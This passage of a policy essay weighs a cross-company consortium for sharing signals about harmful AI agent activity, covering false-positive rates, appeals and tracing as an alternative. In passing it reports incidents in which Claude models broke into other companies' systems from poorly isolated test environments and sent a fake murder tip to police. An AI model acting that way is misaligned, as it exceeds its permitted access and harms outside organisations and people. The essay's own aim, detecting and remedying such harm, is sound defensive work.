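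Suppose members see a million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A rule based on conduct catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, or about 1,000 a day. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are right, about 8 per cent, which is too few to justify even the half-hour pause. A match with a package that two security companies had examined could easily pass both thresholds.

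The cost also grows with the number of businesses that depend on the listed item. If a member wrongly listed a tool that 500 retailers used, a half-hour pause would cost them $1 million in total at the same rate. The company that made the mistake would lose nothing, so it would have little reason to be careful unless the consortium recorded who added each entry and could suspend careless contributors.

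Appeals would need to be decided in minutes or hours, whereas a social network can take days. To appeal, an operator would need to know which entry had stopped its agent, but a malicious operator could get the same information. A reasonable compromise would be to tell only operators who have proved their identity, and to make every entry for an account or domain expire unless someone renewed it. Appeals against conduct signals would take the longest, because the evidence would be in the operator's and the developer's logs.

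The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Condition | Terrorist content | Files | Credentials and domains | Operator accounts | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fingerprint | Mostly | Mostly, for packages | Keys yes, domains briefly | Until the operator opens another | No |
| Agreement on harm | On the core | Strong for malicious code | Strong | Depends on the offence | Weak |
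| Someone able to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a company hosts the model | Mainly the developer |
| Warning outruns harm | For later copies | For later installations | Within hours at best | For the next attack | Rarely |
| Tolerable false matches | With human review | Yes | With expiry dates | With an investigation | Not for automatic blocks |
| Trustworthy contributors | Mostly | Others can check the file | Others can sometimes check | Hard to check | Hard to check |
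| Enough participation | Partly | A few registries go far | Partly | Not for self-hosted models | No |

### The case for a consortium

No single company can see all of an agent's attack. The companies that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic didn't know about them until it searched. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that safety can't depend on the agents alone. It calls for shared systems outside them that attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature than the rest.

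Public disclosure can't fill the gap by itself. In its October report, Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed and gave fewer details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A confidential exchange could pass the omitted details to companies with the same weaknesses. The public AI Incident Database's entry on Anthropic's July disclosure collects 16 reports. It helps researchers but came far too late for anyone installing the package.

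The new US reporting rules don't create such an exchange either. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. The announcement set out no penalties, according to Aydogan. Notifying the people already affected also doesn't warn those who might be affected next. OpenAI's disclosure quickly led Anthropic to find its own incidents, which suggests that developers would find more problems if they routinely heard about each other's.

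### The case against one

In these two cases, Anthropic sent the most important notices directly to the affected organisations, without needing a shared list. Both cases began with failures that Anthropic could have fixed alone. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. A consortium might have given Anthropic another chance to notice the break-ins, but closer monitoring of its own tests would have been quicker and would not have put other companies' agents at risk.

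Chocron and colleagues' tracing method is also an alternative to a shared list. A victim asks a developer about one session, and only that developer learns of the suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer can see that from its logs and leave the account alone. By contrast, a wrong entry on a shared list could block a business from many services at once, and one of its competitors might have added the entry.

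A consortium would work best for malicious packages, which existing databases already cover, and worst for agents that criminals run on their own machines. It could closely police operators who sign their requests and answer complaints, while hardly affecting those who do neither.

These objections are strong against a list that stops agents automatically, but much weaker against an exchange in which developers, registries and payment companies send each other leads about accounts and investigate before acting. A mistaken lead would then waste an analyst's time rather than cut off a business's income. Such an exchange would look more like Lantern than GIFCT. Members could still block confirmed malicious files at once, and they could share descriptions of harmful conduct so that developers could search their own logs for it, as Anthropic did in July.
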